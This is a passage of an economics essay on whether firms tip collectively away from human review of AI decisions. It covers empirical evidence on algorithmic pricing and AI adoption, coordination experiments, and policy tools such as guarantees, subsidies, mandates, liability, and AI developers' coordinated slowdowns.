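AI systems could also reconsider a firm's policy far more often than its managers do. If the systems forecast rivals' moves and could change policy every week at no cost, Banerjee and Wang's formula implies that either path could be self-fulfilling from about 99.9% of starting points. If the industry faced frequent public shocks, it would instead follow the risk-dominant choice almost immediately. In both cases the past would lose most of its influence. The cost of rehiring and training reviewers would limit this effect, since software can change a policy faster than a firm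 can rebuild a team. Systems that learned only from past results would behave more like the short-sighted lenders, and the starting point would still determine the outcome.

Firms might also hand the choice to the same provider. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, study players who let an intermediary, such as a platform, act for them. In the original lending table, a provider acting for both lenders could have both review, have both automate, or alternate between these two states. Neither lender would gain by withdrawing and committing to one policy, so they would reach whichever state the provider preferred.

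In the prisoner's dilemma version, where automating alone earns 12, the result depends on whether the provider can respond when a lender withdraws. If it cannot, both lenders automate. If it can respond by automating the other lender's decisions, a lender that withdraws is guaranteed only 6, so the provider could keep both lenders at review, where each earns 10. The provider could use the same power to keep prices high, and Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg are mainly concerned with preventing harmful coordination of that kind.

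## Evidence that rivals' automation raises the gain from automating

To test whether automation by rivals raises a firm's gain from automating, a researcher has to know what the firm would earn with and without human review, both when few rivals have automated and when many have. Finding that firms in an industry automate at about the same time isn't enough.

For two identical firms, measuring this effect requires a firm's profit in four cases, with and without its own automation and with and without its rival's. The opening lending table gives all four, and there the rival's automation raised the gain from automating from −1 to +3. Real data never contain all four profits at once, because each firm has already made one choice and so have its rivals.

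### Why firms automate together

Firms may automate around the same time without any strategic complementarity. To tell the possible reasons apart, suppose a court orders one automated lender to restore human review because of a procedural mistake. The effect on a rival depends on why the lenders automated.

| Why lenders automated together | Effect of the court order on a rival |
|---|---|
| Software became cheaper for everyone | None |
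| They use the same vendor, which changed a default setting | None |
| They copy one another out of habit | It may copy the change, but its gain from automating stays the same |
| They learned from one another that automation pays | None, because the order contains no news about what automation earns |
| Strategic complementarity | Its gain from automating falls |

Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the general difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who saw a person and their reflection move together, but knew nothing about mirrors, couldn't tell which caused the other to move. Likewise, a group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the group influences its members.

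Suppose each lender automates a share y of its decisions, where

y = kx + Jȳ.

Here x is a cost saving common to all lenders, ȳ is the industry's average share, and J measures how strongly a lender responds to that average. Averaging over lenders gives ȳ = kx/(1 − J). If k is 1 and J is 0, lenders ignore one another and ȳ = x. If k and J are both 0.5, lenders respond strongly to one another, but ȳ still equals x. Data on savings and automation from any number of industries would look the same in both cases.

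To separate the effect of rivals' automation from that of shared local conditions, a researcher needs something that makes rivals automate but doesn't affect the firm directly. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Lin of electronic medical records in US hospitals, which uses links between hospitals in the same chain. If a hospital adopts electronic records because its chain has done so in other cities, its local rivals face a new adopter for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

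### Two petrol stations

The best evidence on the four profits comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of pricing software at German petrol stations. The software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed prices, but they did not know which stations used the software.

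The researchers inferred which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing from changes in how the stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the four researchers, lists the four signs they used: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

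Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having a better manager. The researchers therefore used an instrument, meaning something that influences adoption and should affect margins only through it. A brand's headquarters can help its stations pay for new technology, whatever any one station's circumstances. The researchers couldn't observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. The instrument would fail if brands also changed their pricing policy in some other way when they promoted the software.

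Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%, according to Clark and Ershov. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate for markets with two stations was 28% in one earlier draft of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) and 38% in another (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021). MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% for markets with two or three stations when it announced a talk by Ershov.

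Average margins can show whether a rival's adoption raises the gain from adopting. In the 2020 and 2021 drafts, the average margin in a town with two stations doesn't change when only one adopts the software. Suppose each station has a margin of 100 if neither adopts and 140 if both do. If a lone adopter's margin is 100 + x, its rival's must be 100 − x. Before the cost of the software, a station gains x by adopting if its rival hasn't adopted, and 140 − (100 − x) = 40 + x if its rival has. The rival's adoption therefore raises the gain by 40, whatever x is.

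But x decides whether the town has two stable states. Suppose the software costs 5:

| Lone adopter's margin | Its rival's margin | Gain if the rival has not adopted | Gain if the rival has adopted | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | −15 | +25 | Neither adopts, or both do |
| 100 | 100 | −5 | +35 | Neither adopts, or both do |
| 110 | 90 | +5 | +45 | Both adopt |

The calculation assumes that stations are identical and treats margin as profit. A station's profit also depends on how much petrol it sells, and a lone adopter might win or lose customers while the average margin stayed the same. The study therefore suggests complementarity but doesn't prove it. It also measures the gain from adoption without testing whether stations adopted because their rivals had. Lin's approach could be applied to petrol brands to test this, by checking whether a station adopts too when a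 rival across the road is pushed to adopt by its headquarters.

The effect may also be too slow for managers to notice. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. A manager who judged the software after six months would have seen no benefit from the rival's adoption.

Most adopters probably gave up human review of prices when they used the software, since its developers say that a large majority let it run without human intervention. But the complementarity probably comes from weaker competition. Where all stations had adopted, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which made cutting prices less worthwhile. Each station then gains when its rivals adopt, and drivers pay more. The petrol study provides no evidence of the pressure in the lending example, where automated rivals hurt a lender by taking its applicants.

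### Shared software and undercutting

The researchers could not observe whether competing stations used the same software. This matters because a vendor that serves several competitors might consider all of them when setting each one's prices. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) finds similar behavior among outside providers that bid in electricity markets for the owners of grid batteries. The paper reports that these providers take account of how one battery's bids affect the earnings of others they serve, and that 83% of the effect they capture falls on batteries that belong to other firms.

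In such a market, the gain from handing over decisions depends on how many rivals use the same provider. Two industries could both have an automated share of 60%, but if one has a single provider and the other has ten, the pressure on the remaining firms could be quite different. A shared provider can be a source of complementarity, or a confounder if it only makes clients change at the same time.

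*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that rivals' automation can reduce the gain from automating. Participants chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm, which some of them could override. The experiment found only limited evidence that algorithms raised prices when adoption was voluntary. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged further adoption. A seller who sets prices by hand can profit by slightly undercutting algorithms that keep prices high, so manual pricing may become more attractive as rivals adopt. In Germany, where stations using algorithms matched price cuts at once, undercutting would have been much less profitable. The sign of β may therefore depend on how fast the software reacts.

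### Funds that hold the same shares

Meng and Chen tested their model of conformity among investment managers on the holdings that large US managers report every quarter. The data cover 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024, but the main comparisons stop in 2022 and include only managers with at least $500 million, which leaves between about 1,600 and 3,000 managers per quarter.

The reports don't show who uses AI, so Meng and Chen use the number of company filings that mention artificial intelligence as a proxy for its spread. That number rose from 196 in 2013 to 7,648 in 2020. For some comparisons, they use managers that disclose AI as the AI group. Neither measure shows whether a manager relies on AI or whether a person still approves the trades.

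Portfolios did become more alike. On a scale where 0 means no shared holdings and 1 means identical proportions, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Other changes over those years, including the growth of a few very large technology companies, could also have contributed, so Meng and Chen used an instrumental variable.

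It multiplies the share of a manager's portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities in 2013–2015 by how similar all the other managers' portfolios are in a given quarter. The share is interpreted as openness to systematic, technology-based strategies. The idea is that managers who were more open to technology would respond more strongly as the rest of the market converged.

This brings back the reflection problem. The instrument uses the average similarity of a manager's peers to explain the manager's own similarity, and leaving the manager out of the average doesn't remove the shocks that hit everyone. As Meng and Chen interpret them, the first-stage results also concern how well the instrument predicts similar portfolios, not the use of AI. Meng and Chen control for large companies and passive funds, and they get a consistent estimate from a second instrument based on the chipmaker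 Nvidia's data centre revenue. Placebo versions based on mentions of blockchain or cloud computing have no significant effect. These checks rule out some alternative explanations, but Meng and Chen call the evidence suggestive.

Meng and Chen use dispersion ratios for a narrower test, comparing how widely returns differ within pairs of managers from the same group in stressed and calm markets. If AI managers share errors, as the model assumes, the spread among them should be about the same in both. If managers instead have to sell at different speeds because of their debts, the spread should widen under stress. The ratio of stressed to calm dispersion was 1.08 for AI managers and 1.41 for the others, and only the second differed significantly from 1.

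That is consistent with shared errors. But a real increase could easily go undetected in quarterly data with few crises, and a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ. Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't establish complementarity, since similar software can lead two managers to make the same mistakes without either gaining from the other's purchase. Meng and Chen would have to show that the profit advantage of AI managers over human ones grows as more managers use AI.

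### Telling firms about their rivals

Researchers can avoid much of the reflection problem by changing what firms believe about their rivals. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, did this with 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. The firms first estimated what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI. Their guesses were 14 percentage points too low on average. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true shares for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy together.

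Firms that received the information raised their estimates of the share of domestic peers investing in AI by 4.3 percentage points. They planned to spend 10.1% of their investment over the next year on AI, compared with 8.3% among the other firms. After separating the effects of the two figures, Baumann and colleagues estimate that when a firm believes one more percent of its domestic peers invest in AI, the share of investment it plans to spend on AI rises by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. Because the firms that received the information were chosen at random, a common fall in costs or a shared vendor cannot explain the difference in planned spending.

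Learning can explain the response. As with Block's announcement, the news may make a firm fear falling behind, or may simply raise its opinion of AI. Baumann and colleagues find a stronger response in less concentrated domestic markets, which fits the fear of falling behind, but they regard this as suggestive. The distinction matters in practice because learning stops once firms know what AI can do, whereas competitive pressure lasts as long as rivals stay automated.

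An earlier experiment gave a different result for AI. Cullen and colleagues told half of about 3,000 Italian firms about their competitors' use of AI and robots. Expecting one more percentage point of competitors to adopt these technologies raised a firm's planned adoption of robots by 0.70 points. It had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the study couldn't rule out a modest one. About half of the firms expected to adopt AI by 2027 anyway, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so there was less room for an increase.

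That article attributes the response on robots to fear of falling behind, but the paper's conclusion is more cautious. The effect was somewhat larger in concentrated markets, where competition should matter less, but the differences were too imprecise to be statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part.

Neither estimate demonstrates a tipping point, even if all of the response comes from competition. Cooper and John's condition for multiple equilibria requires firms to respond at least one for one at some level of their rivals' automation. The robot estimate of 0.70 would multiply a shock by about 1/(1 − 0.70), or 3.3, and leave a single equilibrium. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true response could exceed one, and an average can hide a range in which firms respond more strongly. The 0.57 for AI can't be compared with one, because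 it relates the amount a firm spends to the number of firms that spend anything. Firms could all spend more on AI without any new firm starting. The model Baumann and colleagues use to frame their experiment assumes that the total response stays below one, so it has only one equilibrium despite its strong complementarities.

Both studies measured plans. Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry, and followed them for longer. If the respondent had substantial authority over decisions, the firm was more likely to have adopted AI a year later. News about competitors led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, a sign of competition. It made firms that had not yet adopted AI more optimistic about their business, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of being left behind.

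### What adoption surveys count

Official surveys measure AI use, not the loss of human review, and even AI use is hard to measure. For Italy in 2025, Cullen and colleagues quote adoption rates of 8.2% from an EU survey of firms with at least 10 employees and about 27% from the Bank of Italy's survey of firms with at least 20. The difference in minimum firm size seems too small to explain a threefold gap, so the surveys probably count different things as AI.

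Most use also appears to leave people in place. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the US firms using AI use it to support people in their tasks, and only 2% report cutting jobs. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of firms say AI has had no effect on their employment or productivity in the past three years. A firm can stop reviewing AI's decisions without cutting jobs, so these figures don't tightly limit how large the automated share could be. But they suggest that peer effects on "AI adoption" are mostly effects on the use of tools that help people work.

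Adoption can also spread widely without firms copying or fearing one another. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, models firms that must pay a fixed cost to use AI. Large firms can spread the cost over more sales, so they adopt first, and smaller ones follow as AI becomes cheaper or better. Sales become more concentrated in large firms until about 15% of firms have adopted, and less concentrated after that. Firooz and colleagues put current US adoption at about 18%.

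The evidence from job advertisements partly fits. Between 2010 and 2018, US industries where demand for AI skills grew faster also became more concentrated, but that relationship almost vanished from 2019 to 2025.

In the model, an industry of large firms would adopt AI early and together even if none of them responded to the others, so studies of peer effects need to account for firm size when comparing industries. The model also contains a force that works against complementarity. AI producers need energy, which is in fixed supply, so wider use raises the energy price and makes AI more expensive for everyone else.

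### Coordination in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments show how people choose when there are several equilibria. They can't show whether lenders face complementarity, because the experimenter builds it into the payoffs.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had each player pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earned, in dollars,

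0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player does best by matching the lowest number chosen by the others, so any number is an equilibrium if everyone picks it. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

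If the number stands for how thoroughly a lender reviews, the experiment represents an industry whose reputation depends on its most careless member. Large groups then end up in the worst equilibrium, although nobody gains from it. Review is easier to sustain in the lending example, because at a saving of 2 a lender still prefers it when 40% of its rivals have dropped it. A 1991 experiment by the same three researchers is closer to that example, because payoffs depended on the group's median choice. Those groups stayed at the median from their first round, as one would expect if the starting point determines which equilibrium a group reaches.

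Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested the claim that public information brings back multiple equilibria. Participants chose between a safe option and one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the exact payoff, and in others each person saw a private estimate of it. Most people followed a cutoff in both, and their behaviour was about as predictable with public information as without it. They took the risky option more readily when information was public, which brought them closer to the best outcome for the group. An industry's response to a published forecast of AI's savings may therefore be more predictable than the theory implies, though lenders have much more at stake than experimental subjects and differ more from one another.

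### Looking for two stable levels

None of these studies has found two stable levels of human review in otherwise similar industries. The petrol study comes closest. It compares towns where no station adopted the software with towns where all did, but it doesn't show that both situations would last or that the towns had the same costs.

An experiment could look for two levels of review in regional markets for small-business loans. Suppose that most lenders in 100 such markets have dropped review. A regulator pays a share of the lenders in each market to restore it for two years, and a lottery sets that share between none and 80%. The regulator plants errors to check that the review is real, as Yin and colleagues proposed.

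During those two years, every lender also sends a random sample of its applications to a reviewer and decides another sample automatically. The difference in profit per application between the samples is the lender's gain from automating, including the loss avoided when applicants would have tired of waiting for a reviewer and gone elsewhere. If this gain is higher in markets where more rivals remain automated, β is positive. The lottery rules out common costs and shared vendors as explanations. The comparison would still miss effects on a lender as a whole, such as a change in its reputation or in the supply of trained reviewers.

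Then the payments stop. If the lenders resemble the identical ones with a tipping point of 50%, markets where 70% of lenders have restored review should move to full review, and markets where 30% have done so should return to automation. If there is only one stable state, all the markets should return to the same automated share.

A lender might also keep its new reviewers just because it has already hired and trained them. To measure this, the regulator could pay only one lender in some of the markets. If that lender keeps its reviewers after the payments end, even though all its rivals have automated, its own switching costs are enough to explain the decision.

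A temporary law could provide a cheaper test. If some regions required human review for a few years and then repealed the requirement, researchers could check whether lenders there kept using human review. Because legislatures don't adopt laws at random, the comparison would need neighbouring regions with similar lenders, and records that began well before the law.

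## Coordinating to keep human review

If every lender in the running example has automated, each earns 5, although each would earn 10 if they all restored human review. No lender restores it alone, because the gain from automating, D(a) = −3 + 6a, is 3 when a = 1, so the first to return would lose 3. Lenders could escape by coming to expect one another to restore review, or they or a government could lower the gain from automating.

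| Instrument | Effect on the gain from automating, D(a) | Direct cost if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | None, but it may change the automated share that lenders expect | Nothing |
| Guarantee | Lowers D when many rivals have automated | Nothing |
| Temporary subsidy | Lowers D until the industry passes the tipping point | About 0.75 per lender |
| Mandate or liability | Lowers D at every automated share | Enforcement for as long as the rule lasts |

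### Promises and conditional pledges

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that rivals learn nothing from promises in games like this one. Every lender wants its rivals to review, so it would promise to review whether or not it intended to.

People turn out to be more trusting than this. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the argument on students in Barcelona. They played in random pairs, and one player in each pair sent a written message about what they intended to do. Both earned 90 points if they cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other earned 80. Both players cooperated in 86% of pairs with messages, compared with 13% to 21% without them.

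To prefer cooperating, a player in these games had to be between 67% and 88% sure that the other would cooperate. In the opening table, a lender has to be 75% sure that its rival will review, so the experiment is a reasonable comparison for two lenders. Promises failed in the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, which used the same kind of message. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

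Behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. A lender's promise to keep human review should therefore carry more weight if the lender makes it before signing a contract for automated decisions.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players announce their plans and found more support for Aumann. By Charness's account, players who had both announced cooperation then cooperated only 50% of the time, compared with 96% in a similar game where a player who didn't cooperate had no reason to care what the other did. Promises among lenders are of the less reliable kind, and an industry of 100 lenders involves many more of them than a two-player game.

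A conditional pledge is safer to make. Suppose 100 automated lenders can each sign a pledge to restore review, which takes effect when the sixtieth lender signs. A signatory loses nothing if fewer than 60 sign. If at least 60 sign and keep their word, at most 40% of lenders are still automated, D(a) is at most −0.6, and review is the better choice anyway. Setting the threshold at 60 instead of 51 leaves room for a few signatories to cheat.

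Lenders may still not sign the pledge if they expect nobody else to sign. Each lender must also be able to bring back its reviewers at short notice, which is hard if they have left. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pledge would also need a penalty for lenders that break it.

### Guarantees

A guarantee addresses a lender's fear of being the only one to keep human review. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption Externalities as Public Goods*, studied goods that are worth more to each user when more people use them. A guarantor can promise to compensate users if too few others join, and the promise costs nothing if everybody joins.

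Suppose an industry fund promises each lender that uses human review a yearly payment of 6a − 2.9 whenever that amount is positive, where a is the share of lenders that have automated. A lender then earns at least 0.1 more from review than from automation, whatever the value of a. All lenders therefore choose review, so a is zero and the fund pays nothing.

The fund still needs money, because the guarantee works only if lenders believe the fund can pay. With 100 lenders, the most it could owe in one year is about 40, when roughly three quarters of them have automated. If more automate, the fund owes more to each lender that keeps review, but the total falls because fewer of those lenders remain.

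Cheaper AI can turn the guarantee into a permanent expense. If the saving s rises from 2 to 4, the fund has to promise 6a − 0.9, but it still pays nothing as long as everyone reviews. If s rises to 6, automating pays 1 more than review even for a lender that is the only one to automate. To keep review, the fund would then have to pay every lender slightly more than 1 a year indefinitely.

Payments should depend on the industry's automated share, not on a lender's own losses, or the fund would rescue badly run lenders. The fund would also have to test whether the reviews are real, because a lender whose reviewers approve automated decisions without examining them saves most of the cost of reviewing and could still claim the money.

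### Paying lenders to return

Once an industry has automated, someone may have to pay lenders to restore human review. If lenders look only at current profit, the first to restore it needs a payment of 3 to cover a year's loss. The required payment falls to 1.5 when 75% of lenders are still automated and to zero at 50%, after which the remaining half restore review without payment. The payments average 1.5 across the half of the industry that receives them, or 0.75 across all lenders.

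This assumes that the first half of the lenders return quickly enough for a single payment to cover each lender's loss. If lenders instead return one a month and the government covers their losses until the industry reaches the tipping point, the bill for 100 lenders rises from about 75 to about 104.

Lenders that try to predict their rivals' choices pose another problem. Suppose the government makes all 100 lenders the same offer. A lender that expects everyone else to refuse will accept only if the offer is at least 3, so ruling out that outcome costs 300. Unequal offers are cheaper:

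1. The government offers the first lender slightly more than 3, so it restores review whatever the others do.
2. The second lender knows this, so it needs slightly less.
3. The offers continue to fall until about half the lenders have a reason to return.
4. The rest can work out that half the industry will review, so they return for nothing.

The total is again about 75, a quarter of the cost of equal offers. Segal (2003) analysed such "divide and conquer" schemes in *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities*. Winter (2004) showed in *Incentives and Discrimination* that when people's efforts are complements, the cheapest way to ensure that everyone makes an effort can be to pay identical people different amounts.

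Lenders would have to see one another's offers and follow the reasoning, which would be hard for the ninetieth lender in the queue. They would also compete for the early places. Worse, a lender that foresaw the scheme might automate now to collect a payment for returning to human review. A government could reduce this problem by drawing the order by lot and excluding lenders that automated after it announced the scheme.

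### A temporary bridge or a lasting tax

Banerjee and Wang derive similar policies for their model of a town where service firms choose between human teams and automation. They prove that when both states are stable, the town is better off with human teams, counting profits, customers' benefits and what workers gain from having jobs. Payments to a distant AI supplier count as a loss to the town, so a national government might judge differently.

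A firm that rebuilds its team ignores two benefits to others. Customers may value human work at more than they pay for it, and the team's spending brings business to other firms. The corrective tax on automation equals the sum of these benefits.

Even the right tax may leave the town automated, because the tax reflects the effect of one firm's choice. When almost every firm has automated, rebuilding a single team may cost more than it is worth to the whole town. Rebuilding all the teams could still be worthwhile, because each one adds customers for the others. Banerjee and Wang therefore add a temporary payment, which they call a bridge, to get the town past the range where rebuilding one team alone isn't worth the cost.

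By their formulas, the central case doesn't need this extra payment. If automated firms at least break even, the corrective tax is at least 6% of a full payroll, while a firm needs only 1.78% to rebuild its team when all others have automated. The payment matters more where AI can replace nearly the whole team. An automated firm can then survive on a very small margin, so the extra trade from rebuilding its team is worth little to it.

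A government that only wanted to move the town to the state with human teams would need a smaller incentive than the corrective tax. For a firm with a full payroll of $1 million, slightly more than $17,800 a year would be enough. The government could pay a subsidy, tax unattended AI by that amount, or buy services that people have checked. The tax has the advantage that nobody pays it once all firms have rebuilt their teams.

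When the support can end depends on what firms expect. The table uses the earlier assumptions that firms get a chance to revise every five years on average, discount the future at 5% a year and can switch for free.

| Firms | Support can end when the automated share falls below | Time to get there from full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, or confident that others will rebuild | 48% | 3.7 years |
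| Looking ahead and possibly pessimistic | 7% | 13.6 years |

When 40% of firms are automated, a firm currently earns more with a human team than with automation. It may still automate if it expects later firms to do so, and the town then moves back toward automation. Below 7%, so few firms are automated that automating isn't worthwhile even for a firm that expects later firms to automate.

If public shocks keep arriving and firms can revise their choices almost continuously, temporary support fails where automation is risk-dominant, because the town returns to automation when the support ends. Keeping human teams then requires a permanent change in payoffs. In the central case, a permanent subsidy of about 0.07% of payroll would make human teams risk-dominant.

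Support must also be permanent if AI can displace 40% of a team, because a firm then gains by automating even if no other firm does. If automation is also better for the town, Banerjee and Wang recommend no correction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that the automation tax in their model might shrink over time if the revenue paid for retraining, because workers who recover more of their income after losing their jobs cut their spending less.

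These amounts are for whole teams, not reviewers, but the same reasoning about timing applies. A regulator that pays lenders to restore review, and stops paying once half of them have restored it, is relying on the lenders' optimism.

### Mandates, liability and the rubber stamp

A legal duty to keep human review lowers D(a) by the expected penalty for breaking it. In the running example, the expected penalty must exceed 3 to make review the best choice whatever rivals do. A fine of 20 with a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of only 2, which raises the tipping point from 50% to 83% but leaves full automation stable.

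A lender's chance of being caught without human review may depend on how many other lenders have dropped it. Suppose a regulator can investigate ten lenders a year and complaints lead it straight to the offenders. If five lenders have dropped review, it catches all five. If all 100 have, each faces a 10% chance of being caught that year. The same law is therefore a much weaker deterrent in an industry that has already automated than in one that still reviews.

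The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too heavily, override its output and stop it. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

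This differs from human review because, for most systems, the Act doesn't require a person to check every decision before it takes effect. A lender whose staff watch a dashboard and can halt the software might comply even though it would count as automated in the models. The duty also concerns individuals' credit, so it generally doesn't cover loans to companies.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A forward-looking lender may keep its reviewers until then to avoid rehiring them. But each postponement makes another seem more plausible, and if the industry tips away from human review before the duty applies,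 the law will have to restore it.

Mandates can also make things worse if regulators accept a signature as proof of review. Suppose a lender keeps one clerk to approve everything. It saves 1.5 instead of 2, and its expected cost of errors and liability falls from 5 to 3 because it can tell a court that a person made the decision. If the clerk is as fast as the software, the gain from switching to this rubber stamp is

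1.5 − 3 + 6a = −1.5 + 6a.

The tipping point for losing real review is then 25%, half what it was without a mandate. An inspector could tell the clerk from a real reviewer by planting known errors, a method Yin and colleagues proposed for paying reviewers, but probably not by reading the lender's procedures.

Liability raises r, the expected cost of errors. If courts raised it from 5 to more than 8, every lender in the example would keep review. Unlike a mandate, liability lets a lender automate where mistakes are rare or harmless. But it works only if somebody notices the mistake, and an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses may never learn of the error.

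The legal standard also affects the tipping point. Under a rule of reasonable care, a court may compare a lender with its competitors, so dropping review looks less careless once most of them have done it. If this lowered r from 5 to 3 as the industry went from no automation to full automation, β would rise from 6 to 8 and the tipping point would fall to 37.5%. Strict liability would not have this effect, because a lender would pay for unreviewed errors however common its practice was.

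Legislators may be tempted to offer relief from liability in exchange for a mandate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, arguing against such a trade for AI developers. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even if they comply with safety legislation, but he also says liability alone is not enough. The clerk example supports keeping companies liable, because the mandate caused harm by lowering r.

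### Competition law and rivals outside the agreement

Lenders that agree to keep human review are competitors agreeing not to use a cheaper, faster method. Their profits rise from 5 to 10 each, and some of that increase may come from borrowers, who would otherwise get quicker decisions and lower prices. A competition authority would want to know what borrowers got in return.

AI developers already face this problem. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. According to the headline, the administration thinks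 this would protect the companies from competition.

Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) presents a debate over whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. An article in Just Security points out that official advice on a planned collaboration often takes months, which is too slow for urgent matters. Lenders have more time, and they could avoid an agreement among themselves by asking a regulator to set the standard or an outside body to certify any lender that meets it.

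An agreement among today's lenders doesn't bind new ones. An entrant has no reviewers, so automating saves it the cost of recruiting and training them as well as their wages. If that raises its saving from 2 to 5.5, it gains 0.5 by automating even when every existing lender reviews. Each successful entrant moves the industry closer to the tipping point.

Foreign rivals have the same effect. Suppose automated foreign lenders hold 40% of the market. If all domestic lenders review, D is −0.6, so they still prefer review, but if a sixth of them switched to automation, the rest would follow. If the foreign share exceeds 50%, domestic lenders want to automate even if they all trust one another to keep review. A government can prevent this by applying its rules to anyone who lends to its residents. The AI Act takes this approach by covering foreign companies when they use a system's output in the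 EU.

### Restraint among AI developers

In November 2026, two leading AI developers made public statements about slowing the development of more capable AI. The statements show how firms try to coordinate restraint, though they are not about whether a person checks AI's decisions.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on these limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

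In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation and presents the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken on its own as a demonstration. Lotz (2026) describes two of these steps in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

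Whether such steps can spread depends on the type of game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. The lending game carries the same risk, since a lone reviewer loses 3. The situation Axios describes is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would still race knowing that all the others had slowed down.

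An article in Lawfare quotes a leading lab as saying it expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably did so. If companies that say this mean it, they have a coordination problem, which reliable verification could be enough to solve. But Aumann's objection applies here too, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to pause, and so would have reason to say the same thing.

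Amodei describes another way for restraint to spread, the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the lending model's terms, this lowers D directly, because a firm that drops a practice loses good staff. It could work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the effect were large enough. The evidence is Amodei's own account. A practice that helps recruitment is also easier to copy than a delay that gives up part of a lead.

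The developers' game differs from the lenders' in three other ways. There are few companies, so each can hope to influence the others by moving first. A lead in AI research may last, whereas a lender that loses one month's applicants can compete for the next month's. Mistakes could also harm people far outside the market.

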